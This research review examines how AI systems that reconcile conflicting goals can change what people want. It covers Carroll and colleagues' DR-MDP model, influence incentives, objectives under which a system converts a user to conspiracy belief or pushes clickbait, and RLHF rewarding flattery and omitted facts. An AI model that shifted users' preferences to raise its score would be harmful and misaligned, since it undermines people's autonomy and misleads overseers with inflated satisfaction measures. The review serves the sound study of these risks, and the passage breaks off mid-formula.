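# How AI systems that reconcile conflicting goals can change what people want

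## Conflicting goals and two ways to reconcile them

Many AI systems serve several goals at once. An office climate controller sets one temperature for people who prefer different ones. An ad-supported chatbot answers a user's questions while earning its owner money from companies that want to sell the user something. A video feed serves someone who wants to keep watching tonight but this morning wanted to be asleep by eleven. These goals conflict, so the people who build such systems need a way to reconcile them.

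One way to reconcile conflicting goals is compromise, which takes what each party wants as given and looks for an outcome that balances those wants. The other is preference change, which alters what one or more of the parties want so that they disagree less. People often do both. A mediator between two neighbours arguing over a hedge may help them find a middle ground, or may persuade one of them to stop caring about the hedge. Software that talks with millions of people and adjusts to their reactions can also do both, and its makers may not know which it is doing.

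Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with people's intentions or values, have mostly thought about compromise. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that most of the field treats preferences as fixed targets to infer and then optimise. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already called for a separate "preference science" to study how AI systems change what people want.

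### Preference, belief and choice

Joan sets out to buy a steel kettle but buys a glass one instead. Her beliefs may have changed, because she read that the steel model's lid leaks. Her preferences may have changed, so that she now wants to watch the water boil, which never mattered to her before. Or only her choice may have changed, because the shop moved the glass kettle to the top of its web page and she took the first decent one she saw.

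A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes by how much they want them. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, counts four uses of the word, and points out that a waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer the soup or the salad only wants to know which one she chooses. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining all preferences this way, by choices alone, without reference to mental states. That definition doesn't help with questions about influence, because it can't distinguish between Joan's three stories.

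The border between belief and preference needs more care, since the news about the leaking lid also changes how Joan ranks the two kettles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the parallel case of someone who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she thinks fluoride prevents cavities, and who may drop the preference if she stops believing it. Richard Jeffrey's model, which the entry sets out, makes the separation exact. Give every complete way things could turn out, w, a value u(w). The desirability of an option X is then the average of those values over the cases where X is true, weighted by how probable the person thinks each one is:

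U(X) = Σ P(w | X) · u(w)

Learning about the lid changes P but not u, while coming to like glass changes u. One can often tell which has changed by telling Joan that the report about the lid was false. She will go back to steel if only P had changed, but a new liking for glass would remain.

Not everyone accepts that u changes. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices and information, can explain addiction, fashion and the effects of marketing. If they were right, there would be very little preference change to worry about. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that belief-based models can represent every case. A person who tires of one brand of mustard and starts to like another, for example, does not seem to have learned any fact.

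Nobody observes u directly, so machine-learning researchers usually infer it from choices. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard model, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β · E[U(c)]). E[U(c)] is the value the person expects from the choice, and β measures how reliably they pick the best option. At zero they choose at random, and as β grows they approach perfect consistency. The leaking lid changes the expectation, the new taste changes U, and the reordered page changes which kettles Joan looks at, which the formula leaves out. Anyone who sees only the purchase cannot tell these apart. Reversing the signs of both β and U also leaves every probability the same, so one record of choices fits both a person who pursues what they want and a person who reliably pursues the opposite. Stuart Armstrong and Sören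 Mindermann proved in 2018 that preferences cannot be separated from rationality by observing behaviour without further assumptions.

Stated preferences are what people say they want when asked, but people may not answer honestly, and the wording of the question affects the answer. Franklin and colleagues add that commercial recommender systems have largely replaced users' ratings with recorded behaviour, because the ratings predicted behaviour less well.

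Most studies of AI influence therefore measure choices or attitudes, and a reader has to ask which of the three changed in each result. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), for instance, measures how much the strength of participants' beliefs changes after they read an AI response, on a scale from −100 to +100 where positive numbers mean movement towards the AI's stance. One of its categories is a "flip", in which the participant changes sides to agree with the AI. A flip is a change of belief, and the person may still want exactly what they wanted before.

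### Between people, with a stakeholder, within one person

People who share a space often disagree about its temperature. Comfy, an app for office buildings, lets workers ask for a burst of warm or cool air, which stops if a colleague in the same space asks for the opposite. *Artificial Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Intelligent Buildings* (2013) describes a more elaborate system for a building called Villa Wega, where each person has a small program that holds their temperature preference. Before a meeting, the programs of the people due to attend negotiate a setting, and the program that controls the room adjusts the radiators to match. The room's program can reopen the negotiation for the people who actually turn up.

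The room's program must also save energy, which creates a conflict between users and a stakeholder. A stakeholder is anyone other than the immediate user whose goals the system takes into account: other users, the operator who runs the system, advertisers, the developer, the public. ChatGPT has this kind of conflict on a very large scale. In October 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported an audience of more than 1.2 billion people a week and over 100,000 advertisers that had run campaigns. According to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, a language model interprets what the user is after across several turns of conversation, runs an auction and places the sponsored item. OpenAI's newest format puts ads beside generated images, and the company says it will label them and that they will not influence ChatGPT's answers,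 as RTTNews' *OpenAI To Introduce Visual Ads In ChatGPT Image Generation* (2026) reports. Even if that holds, the advertiser pays to appear while a person is making up their mind, hoping to change what they choose. The figures show how large the conflict is but don't measure whether anyone's preferences have changed.

One person's goals can also conflict over time. Someone may prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefer, for now, two apples in 51 days to one in 50. When day 50 arrives, they take the one apple. A system that learns from what people do in the moment learns these impatient preferences. Researchers have tested something close to this on Facebook. Kanwal and Tran cite a randomised study in which participants gave up access before the 2018 US election. They read less news, became less politically polarised and reported greater well-being. This could be because people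 want something different when they open the app than when they look back on their week. It could also be because they had misjudged how the app affected their mood, which would be a false belief rather than a conflict between goals.

People have views about which of their own wants should take priority. A smoker, for example, may prefer not to want to smoke. A preference about one's own preferences is called a meta-preference. Meta-preferences can also concern how a preference forms. Someone might be delighted to become a reader of poetry and still object to an app that caused the change without telling them. Franklin and colleagues think any account of acceptable preference change must include meta-preferences, but they add that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary want.

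### Combining preferences as they stand

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups turn conflicting preferences into one decision. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) apply it to AI development, from the decision to build a system to its behaviour in use. They count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the general public. They say that different groups may deserve different weights, and that a democratic process should set those weights.

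Averaging is the simplest method, but it has the well-known weakness that people can gain by exaggerating. If Joan wants 18 degrees and her housemate Peter wants 24, the average is 21. But if Peter claims to want 30, the average becomes 24, which is what he really wanted. With three or more people, using the median instead of the average means that exaggerating no longer helps anyone, provided each person likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite.

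A voting rule picks the option that the largest number of people accept, rather than a midpoint between their preferences. In *Enhancing personalised thermal comfort models with Active Learning for improved HVAC controls* (2023), a model estimates how likely each occupant is to want it cooler, warmer or unchanged at each temperature between 24.5 and 28 degrees. The controller then picks the temperature that the most people would leave unchanged. If several temperatures tie, it picks the highest. In a building that needs cooling, the highest temperature costs the least to maintain, so the tie-break saves the operator money without requiring any occupant's preferences to change.

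A priority order resolves conflicts by rank rather than compromise. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that each instruction to its models carries an authority level and that the higher level prevails in a conflict. UCSF's *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* names the levels as root, system, developer and user. A request for help with a bomb conflicts with a rule that no user can override. The model will generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse is a default with lower authority than the user's request.

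Other designs reconcile goals by weighing reasons. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025) models an assistive robot that must choose between the wishes of a caregiver and those of the person in care. Each reason starts with a score between 0 and 1, and other reasons raise or lower that score by supporting or attacking it. Under the paper's formula, one attacking reason of strength 0.8 lowers a score of 0.5 to about 0.3. The method accounts for what people reject as well as what they want.

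All of these procedures treat preferences as inputs. But a deployed assistant may itself gather those preferences, talk to the people concerned and then compute the answer.

### Two housemates and a thermostat

Suppose an assistant sets the temperature for Joan and Peter, one of whom wants 18 degrees and the other 24, and that each one's dissatisfaction is the square of the difference between the setting and the temperature they want. At 21 degrees, each has a dissatisfaction of 9, for a total of 18. For any two wishes, the midpoint gives the lowest total a compromise can reach, which is half the square of the gap between them.

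Now suppose the assistant first gets Peter to want 20, perhaps by mentioning the heating bill or how well people sleep in a cool room. The gap is now 2, the best setting is 19, and the total is 2.

| Setting | Wishes used to judge it | Joan | Peter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | original (18 and 24) | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| 19 | after the change (18 and 20) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 19 | original (18 and 24) | 1 | 25 | 26 |

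A system that reports present satisfaction appears to have cut dissatisfaction by almost nine tenths, but it has done worse than the plain compromise when judged by what the two people originally wanted. In the extreme case, if the system brings both of them to want 21, total dissatisfaction falls from 18 to zero even though the room's temperature has not changed.

One can reply that Peter really does want 20 degrees now, so 19 nearly satisfies him and his old wish no longer matters. A lower score is better, and 19 degrees scores better than 21 on the new wishes (2 against 10) but worse on the original ones (26 against 18). The scores therefore cannot settle the question until somebody decides which wishes count.

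The example also shows that one person can end up worse off. Measured by his original wish, Peter's dissatisfaction rises from 9 to 25 while Joan's falls from 9 to 1, a division that critics regard as unfair in its own right. If the assistant had instead moved Joan's preference up to 22, the best setting would have been 23 and the measured total would again have been 2. The score gives no reason to change one person's preference rather than the other's, so the assistant changes whichever is easier to move.

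Part of this result depends on squaring the distances. If dissatisfaction were plain distance, the total measured by the original wishes would be 6 at both 21 and 19, split 3 and 3 at 21 and 1 and 5 at 19. The total at 19 measured by the new wishes would be 2, so the apparent gain would remain.

### Shaping by design, by training and by accident

The assistant's makers may have meant to change Peter's mind. Kanwal and Tran point out that advertisers, anti-smoking campaigns and many schools also intend to shape what people want, so intention alone does not make the practice objectionable.

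Training can produce the same result even if nobody asked for it. Suppose the developer rewards the assistant for keeping complaints low, and training tries out many ways of talking to housemates. People like Peter happen to complain less after remarks about sleep and heating bills. Training strengthens whatever raised the score, so the assistant keeps making those remarks, although no line of code mentions Peter's wishes. Franklin and colleagues describe a similar loop in recommender systems, which platforms tune for clicks, purchases and time spent. Behaviour and preference influence each other, so a system that tries to change only behaviour can gradually change what the user likes. They offer this as a preliminary framework, and experiments are needed to find out whether a particular platform does it.

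A system can change what people want without aiming to or being rewarded for it. If Peter finds 24 degrees stuffy after a winter at 21, even an honest compromise has changed what he wants. Kanwal and Tran review psychological research in which people came to value an option more once they had chosen it, mostly when their first preference was weak or uncertain. Their own model separates the trained algorithm's actions from the framing and layout that designers set, so that one can ask which of them influenced a person. This matters because a developer can change the score to remove a reward for changing people, but that won't fix a side effect of the layout.

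Every method of compromise depends on knowing people's wishes, but Kanwal and Tran conclude from decades of decision research that asking people what they want already influences what they want. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's experiments, people favoured a medical treatment when they read about its survival rate but not when they read about its mortality rate, though the probabilities were identical. People also express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. The philosopher Robert Nozick's explanation, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the process of deciding "not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them."

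Such experiments record changes in people's answers, which can shift while what they want stays the same. If a person had no settled want, the question may have helped to create one. The original wishes in the thermostat example are therefore less settled than they appear in the table. Peter may never have put a number on warmth until the assistant showed him a slider that started at 24. If the slider had started at 21, he might have said 22, and the best compromise would then have been 20.

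## Formal models of systems that can change preferences

In the thermostat example, somebody had to decide which of Peter's wishes should count. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) includes that decision in the mathematics that engineers use to train AI systems, and works out when a system does best by changing what its user wants.

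### A person whose reward function can change

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process, which has states (the situations that can arise, such as which videos someone has already watched) and actions (what the system can do, such as recommending another video). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state s′ when the system takes action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′) scores that step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon.

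The reward function never changes. If it represents what a person wants, the model has no room for someone who changes their mind.

A Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, or DR-MDP, has a set of reward functions instead of one. Each belongs to a "cognitive state" θ that the person could be in, and R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score they would give a step while in that state. The transition rule covers the person as well as the world:

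T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that, after action a, the situation becomes s′ and the person's cognitive state becomes θ′. The action appears in the formula, so the system's behavior can affect which reward function the person has next.

People can also score steps that happen while they are in a different state. Someone sober may not want a friend to pour them a fifth drink tonight, even though they know they will ask for it by then. The model keeps both the sober score and the drunk one. A simpler approach would treat the person's mood and tastes as part of the situation in an ordinary decision process. Carroll and colleagues argue that the most natural version of this scores each step by the person's state at that moment, which already assumes that the wishes they have then are the ones that count.

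A cognitive state includes preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects the scores, because methods that learn rewards from people's feedback mix all of these together. Carroll and colleagues think a change of belief should generally not count as a change of reward, but they doubt that anyone can reliably separate the two in practice.

### Influence and the inactive baseline

People change without any help from AI, so a definition of influence needs something to compare against. Let π₀ be the policy of a system that does nothing at every step. The probabilities of the different courses that the person's cognitive state could take under π₀ form the baseline. A policy π influences the person if it makes those probabilities different:

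P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π₀)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that maximises it influences the person in this sense.

Under this definition, keeping someone the same counts as influence if they would otherwise have changed. Side effects also count. If a developer rewards a system only for acting unpredictably, and its random behaviour happens to change what users like, the objective creates an influence incentive even though changing users does not raise the score. Earlier definitions counted only cases where changing the person was a means to more reward. The broader definition suits a question about outcomes, but under it a system can have an "incentive" without having anything like a motive.

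Under this definition, a system either influences someone's preferences or doesn't, however large or small the change. Making someone very slightly more likely to enjoy jazz counts as influence, and so does turning them into a conspiracy theorist. The definition also requires an inactive option to compare against. A news feed that does nothing is a blank page, which nobody would use as the comparison. In an example about a news site, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as the inactive option, reasoning that a site ranked by readers' votes would show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

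### Bob and the conspiracy content

Bob dislikes conspiracy theories. A system can show him conspiracy content, which makes him a believer or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his original state. He scores each action as follows.

| Bob's state | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Believer | −100 | 100 |

The original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even if he becomes a believer, while Bob the believer wants the system always to show it, even if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call a situation like this normatively ambiguous because no policy is optimal under every reward function the person could come to have.

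Now suppose the system adds up Bob's scores, with each step judged by the state he is in when it begins. Doing nothing scores 10 a step, or 10H over a horizon of H steps. Showing him conspiracy content throughout scores −100 on the first step and 100 on each later one, for a total of 100(H − 1) − 100. Over two steps that total is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to convert Bob at once and keep him converted.

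A possible argument for converting Bob is that, if the numbers are right, the believer's enjoyment outweighs one bad moment. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes a point from the original Bob is worth the same as a point from the believer, which philosophers dispute. The assumption also invites exaggeration. The original Bob could block his conversion by raising his dislike in proportion to the horizon, but the believer could raise his enjoyment in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. People do much the same when they exaggerate their preferred temperature to shift an average.

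The same four scores also fit a case that involves no false beliefs. This addresses the objection that Bob's conversion looks like a change of belief, and that giving someone false beliefs is bad whatever he enjoys afterwards. Diana is tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100, or leave her alone, which she scores at 10. Once she has energy, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would say that the system should leave Bob alone but may nudge Diana. A rule based only on the structure of the problem and the scores can't give both answers, because the two cases are mathematically identical. The designer has to use other information, such as how the change came about.

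### Why neither long nor short horizons solve the problem

Bob's numbers are invented, but the pattern is more general. Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem about a person with two possible states, A (original) and B (influenced). Each action has a certain outcome, the person moves from A to B only if the system takes a particular action in a situation it can reach, and they never move back. Let r̄(π, s, θ) be the average reward per step in the long run when the system follows policy π from situation s and cognitive state θ, with each step scored by the person's state at the time. Let s₀ be the starting situation and s_B the one immediately after the influence. Suppose some policy π satisfies

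r̄(π, s_B, B) − max r̄(π′, s₀, A) > ε

where the maximum runs over every policy π′ that never influences the person, and ε is a positive number. Then, for a long enough horizon, every policy that maximises the total influences the person.

If the influenced person can give higher scores on average than the original person ever would, a system that plans far enough ahead will change them. In the proof, reaching the right situation and exerting the influence takes a limited number of steps and loses a limited number of points. After that, the system's advantage over leaving the person unchanged grows with every further step until it exceeds the loss. For example, if the influence loses 1,000 points and then gains one point a step, the gain makes up for the loss after 1,000 steps.

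The theorem relies on strong assumptions. It does not quite apply to Bob, because he returns to his original state when the system stops, although the arithmetic is similar. The theorem also concerns the best possible policy, which a real system may never learn during training.

Keeping a system's horizon short prevents only some kinds of influence. A system that looks one step ahead has no reason to give up 100 points now for a later reward, and it can't carry out influence that takes several steps. But it may still influence people when doing so raises its immediate reward. Consider a site that can show a reader ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait gets a better reaction at first but leaves the reader disillusioned with the site. Suppose a trusting reader scores news at 5 and clickbait at 8, while a disillusioned reader scores them at 2 and 1 and stays disillusioned. A system with a one-step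 horizon picks clickbait for the 8 points. With a two-step horizon, the system starts with news, because news followed by clickbait earns 13 points, while clickbait followed by news earns 10.

That two-step plan still ends in clickbait, because it includes no later steps that clickbait could harm. If the interaction ends after two steps, the system shows the clickbait and betrays the reader's trust. If the system instead makes a new two-step plan at every step and carries out only the first step, it keeps postponing the clickbait and shows news forever.

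YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that this worked. But they warn that a longer horizon may also let a recommender learn to build addictive habits, which increases its reward only after many steps. They leave open whether real recommenders do this.

Even for a single kind of influence, the incentive need not steadily rise or fall as the horizon lengthens. In one of their constructed cases, influence takes two costly steps and then earns a reward that shrinks every step. Influence is the best policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. They expect few such reversals in practice, but a developer who finds no incentive at one horizon has learned little about other horizons.

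A developer may not know a system's planning horizon. In 2016, YouTube chose each recommendation by predicting how long the user's whole session would last. The prediction depended on everything that happened later in the session, even though the system made one choice at a time and so looked short-sighted. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a predictor on the behaviour of its latest version, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that a long-horizon planner would choose. Real platforms also filter and reorder recommendations and serve a changing population, so it's unclear how close they come to that policy.

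### Eight candidate objectives

Changing the horizon doesn't settle whose scores to add up. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that answer this differently, testing them on Bob and on Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy, but he never gets round to it. An AI assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet he will hate it and score each step at −10.

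In the table, r(θ, t) is the score that the person would give step t if they were in state θ. The sums run over all steps up to the horizon, θₜ is the person's actual state at step t, and P₀ is the probability when the system is inactive. Each system maximises the expected value of its expression.

| Objective | Expression | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t) | converts him if the horizon exceeds 2 | leaves him alone |
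| Final | Σ r(θ_final, t) | converts him at any horizon | pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial | Σ r(θ₀, t) | leaves him alone, but keeps a believer a believer | pushes him into poetry and keeps him there |
| Natural shifts | Σₜ Σ_θ P₀(θₜ = θ) · r(θ, t) | leaves him alone | pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Σ r(θₜ, t), using only policies without influence | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |
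| Myopic | r(θₜ, t), one step at a time | leaves him alone, but keeps a believer a believer | pushes him into poetry |
| Privileged | Σ r(θ\*, t) for a chosen θ\* | depends on θ\* | depends on θ\* |
| ParetoUD | no state does worse than under inactivity (see below) | leaves him alone | leaves him alone |

The real-time objective has some appeal because the person living through a moment seems the right one to judge it. It resembles the objective of recommender systems that use reinforcement learning and count each click as reward, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. But it can conflict with a preference the person holds throughout. Suppose someone scores inactivity at 5 and influence at 0 in their original state, and at 25 and 20 in their influenced state. In both states, they prefer that the system do nothing. Over three steps, doing nothing earns 15, while influencing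 them twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system therefore influences them, because they score both options higher in the influenced state.

The final objective relies on hindsight, on the theory that people understand their lives better over time. It gives the system even more freedom, because it ignores objections from earlier states. A single step is enough to make converting Bob worthwhile, because Bob, once converted, scores his conversion at 100. Derek's assistant makes him write poetry until the last step and then lets him stop, so that he looks back on the writing with admiration once he no longer has to do it.

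Carroll and colleagues liken this objective to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method in which people compare a chatbot's answers and training makes it more likely to give the kinds they prefer. The raters judge an answer after reading it, when it has already influenced them. A chatbot can therefore earn higher ratings by flattering them, sounding authoritative or leaving out inconvenient facts.

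The initial objective judges outcomes by the person's starting preferences throughout, but this can still give a system an incentive to influence them. On one interpretation, it resembles training in which developers learn a model of someone's preferences once and then optimise it. If Bob begins as a believer and later comes to his senses by chance, the system converts him back. If a user starts therapy with a chatbot while endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot encourages those patterns even if he would have come to question them. Relearning the preferences now and then may not help, because by then the person may want to stay as the system has kept him. The objective can also lead the system to change a person. Derek starts out ambitious and wants to be a poet, and pursuing that goal makes him a miserable poet whose complaints the objective ignores.

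A cooking game shows how a robot's effect on a player's mild preference between chores can depend on which version of that preference it uses to judge outcomes. The player and robot make soup, which takes three onions and one plate, and the player enjoys whichever task they have done recently. Suppose the player initially enjoys only delivering plates. A robot that maximises real-time reward has a reason to block the plates until the player takes up onions, since a player who loves onions gets three enjoyable deliveries per soup instead of one. A robot that maximises initial reward has a reason to keep the player away from onions, even when carrying one would raise the team's score. This worked example was not run with real players, but it shows how a system can reduce the conflict between a person's tastes and a task by changing the tastes.

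The privileged objective evaluates outcomes by the preferences a person has in one state, which the designer picks. It resembles proposals to act on what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. If the designer picks well, nothing goes wrong in Bob's case. But picking well is the main difficulty, and a system can move a person out of the chosen state in order to satisfy the preferences they had in it, as happens when the designer picks Derek's ambition.

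Two objectives use the inactive baseline. Natural shifts reward scores each step by the states the person would have passed through without the system. This resembles the penalty on preference shifts that researchers have tested in a simulated recommender. But the person's natural development is not always a good guide. Without the assistant, Derek goes on dreaming of poetry, so the objective still scores outcomes by his untested dream. A trusting reader likewise goes on wanting clickbait. Constrained real-time reward bans influence, which protects everyone in these examples but also rules out a tutor who makes a student care about mathematics. In most of the cases that Carroll and colleagues consider, the ban permits only inactivity.

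Myopic reward ignores the future. It fails with clickbait, and with Derek, whose ambition approves of each push at the moment it happens.

The last objective, ParetoUD, doesn't pick a judge. A policy π is unambiguously desirable, the "UD" in the name, if every state the person could reach considers it at least as good as inactivity:

E[Σ r(θ, t) | π] ≥ E[Σ r(θ, t) | π₀] for every θ

From the policies that pass, the system must choose one for which no other passing policy is better for one state and at least as good for the rest. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but staying stuck is the worst outcome by the preferences of every state Taylor could be in. The system may therefore encourage either career, although the rule gives no reason to choose one over the other.

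Kanwal and Tran object that inactivity always passes this test, so the rule would often recommend doing nothing. Taylor's case shows that the rule doesn't always recommend this, but the worry is reasonable. A policy fails if the person would dislike it in even one reachable state, and a state counts as reachable if any policy could produce it. A system that is better at changing people can reach more states, so its policies have more ways to fail. The rule could forbid a highly persuasive tutor to teach because the tutor could also have made the student hate learning. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is conservative, and suggest that if no active policy passes, developers might reconsider whether to build the system.

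The matches between objectives and training methods are loose, and Carroll and colleagues describe the comparison as informal. Reinforcement learning from human feedback appears under both final and myopic reward, because one can treat a chatbot's answer as a sequence of steps or as a single step. The match also depends on whether raters judge their own conversation or someone else's, and on whether their preferences change while they give feedback. The paper's examples prove that each objective can fail, by causing bad influence or by preventing good influence, but they don't show how often trained systems fail in these ways. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designer knows every reward function a person could have and how each arises. Nobody knows this, but they argue that the assumption makes their result stronger, since even perfect knowledge would not settle which objective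 to use.

### From one person's selves to several people

The same model could be applied to a group, since a person's possible selves are a little like people who disagree. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting θ stand for the combined preferences of a collective. This is formally possible, but the resulting single score no longer represents the individual members or their conflicts. To represent them, the model needs a separate cognitive state for each person, and the designer must decide which of a person's states should count and how to weigh one person against another.

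Suppose Anna and Ben own a shop, which Anna wants to sell and Ben wants to keep. Their AI adviser persuades Ben, and now both want to sell. The sale passes a rule that requires both owners to agree as they are today, but it fails a rule that requires all their possible selves to agree, because the original Ben still objects. The second rule would protect Ben from an adviser who wore him down, but it would also block the sale if he had thought it over for a year and was glad he had changed his mind.

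There are reasons to treat a person's possible selves differently from separate people. Anna and Ben both exist and can complain, but many of Ben's possible selves never will exist, and it's not obvious that someone who never exists should have a veto. The system also helps decide which selves come into being, while it normally has no say in who owns the shop. Finally, a benefit to Ben next year can make up for his suffering this year, whereas Anna's gain does nothing to make up for his loss. This makes adding up scores across one life easier to defend than adding them up across people, although both are contested.

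Social choice theory usually avoids these questions by starting from preferences that people already have. Bachmann and colleagues represent an AI system as a function f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y, where X is a request, each P is what one stakeholder says they want, and Y is the answer. They consider requirements such as unanimity and participation. Unanimity means that if everyone prefers one available answer to another, the system must not give the one they like less. Participation means that stating your preferences must never leave you worse off. They point out that a system could violate participation if it used people's stated preferences to pursue its own aim. Preferences may change over time in their model, but the function has no term for how an answer affects later preferences, and an adviser that persuades everyone to want the same thing can easily satisfy unanimity.

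Researchers have also studied robots that serve several people without knowing what each one wants. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) describes a game in which people first choose among options to show the robot their preferences, and the robot then acts to maximise the sum of their payoffs. People may choose misleadingly to steer the robot, but they lose something by doing so, which gives them less reason to try. A follow-up, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Critch and colleagues, 2020), finds that if people earn a large enough share of the rewards through their own work, that work reveals what they want. The danger in both papers is that people mislead the robot, whereas in Bob's case the robot changes him.

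*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) reverses social choice theory by deriving an individual's preferences from the approval and disapproval of the people around them. Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which proves that no voting rule can have four reasonable-sounding properties at once, then applies to how one person's preferences form. Someone who takes in expectations from their family, profession and religion may not end up with a consistent ranking of their options. If so, modeling each person with one reward function at a time is a simplification even before an AI system is involved.

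### Models from 2026

Kanwal and Tran find that most methods for combining many people's values leave out how those values change. Their own control-theory model begins with one person. It follows the state of the world x, the person's preferences θ and their beliefs b, all of which may change after each interaction:

(x′, θ′, b′) ~ P(· | x, θ, b, a, m)

In this model, a is the system's action and m is how designers have set up the interaction. Because beliefs (b) are separate from preferences (θ), the model can represent Bob's conversion as a change of belief, a change of preference or both. Preferences also have layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, so the model can represent a conflict within a person at a single moment.

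The system in this model tries to improve the person's well-being, which it can only estimate. It must keep conflict between the layers, later regret, influence and factual error within set limits, and it should keep the person's options open when it is unsure what they want. The model measures influence as the distance between the average preferences expected with the system and those expected under a baseline policy. Unlike the DR-MDP definition, this gives an amount of influence. But if a system is equally likely to push someone to either of two opposite extremes, the average may not change, even though the person is certain to end up at an extreme. The DR-MDP definition would detect this because it compares whole probability distributions. Kanwal and Tran sketch the model and leave the distance measures, the tolerances and the baseline for others to choose. They expect the problem to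 become harder with several users, whose preferences affect one another.

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, build on this work with a model of a whole population in which everybody has a personal AI assistant. Each person's values are a point V in a space of possible values. The assistant keeps its own estimate M of those values and updates it a little at each step:

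M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

The number λ is how quickly the assistant learns. The person's values then change for four reasons:

V(t+1) = V(t) + random change + c · (N − V) + α · (M − V) + w · (E − V)

N is the average of the values held by the person's neighbours in a social network, and E is the set of values that would serve people best in present circumstances. The numbers c, α and w set how strongly neighbours, the assistant and experience, respectively, influence the person's values.

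The assistant has no goal of changing anyone. It acts on what it has learned about its user, but what it has learned is slightly out of date, so it pulls the user back towards their past. One can work out the size of this effect for a single user with no neighbours and no random change. If E moves steadily by v at each step, the user ends up trailing behind it by a constant distance:

lag = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

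Without the assistant, the lag would be v / w. With α at 0.2 and λ at 0.1, it is three times as long. If the assistant learns faster, with λ at 0.5, the lag is only 40 percent longer than it would be without the assistant. This fits the conclusion of Tomašev and colleagues, who favour more adaptive assistants and warn that those with a fixed strength of alignment can lock people into old values. Their model also contains what they call a trust trap, in which people use the assistant more when it matches them closely, and so may keep relying on it while both fail to keep up with changes in the world.

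Some of these results follow from the model's assumptions. The model uses one number, α, for both how faithfully an assistant follows its picture of the user and how strongly it influences the user, so more alignment means more influence by definition. The value of E determines whether lag is bad. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that the values with the highest payoff are morally right, and they note that resisting social pressure can be a duty.

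The model also shows that influence doesn't always reduce conflict. Neighbours make one another's values more alike, and Tomašev and colleagues study when this eliminates the differences between subcultures. A personal assistant pulls each user back towards their own earlier values, so neighbours come to agree more slowly. The assistant that persuaded Ben did the opposite. It served both owners and could finish its job by changing what one of them wanted.

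## Simulations and training experiments

The theorem about long horizons concerns only the best possible policy. To see which policies systems learn in training, researchers have trained them with simulated people, programs that click, reply and give ratings in place of a person. Researchers can look up a simulated person's preferences directly, which they can't do with a real person. But they also decide beforehand how easily those preferences change, and every result depends on that choice.

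### A recommender that moves its users' tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) represented each simulated user's taste and each item of content as a direction. A user with taste u gets the value u · x from item x, which is high when the two point the same way and negative when they point in opposite directions. At each step the recommender shows a list, and the user picks an item, usually one they will enjoy.

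The researchers adapted the rule for how simulated users' tastes change from an economic model in which people come to want what is convenient to want. Someone whose feed is mostly jazz expects more jazz and moves towards liking it, though their existing taste holds them back. The researchers also made users with certain tastes choose more consistently. Consistent users are easier to please, so a recommender that can move people towards those tastes earns more.

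A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise longer-term engagement shifted users' tastes away from where they started and concentrated them in one small region. A recommender that optimised only for the next choice had the same effect, but a weaker one.

The penalty on preference shifts works by adding two scores to the usual one. For each item x that the user picks at step t, the system earns

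u(t) · x + u(0) · x + n(t) · x

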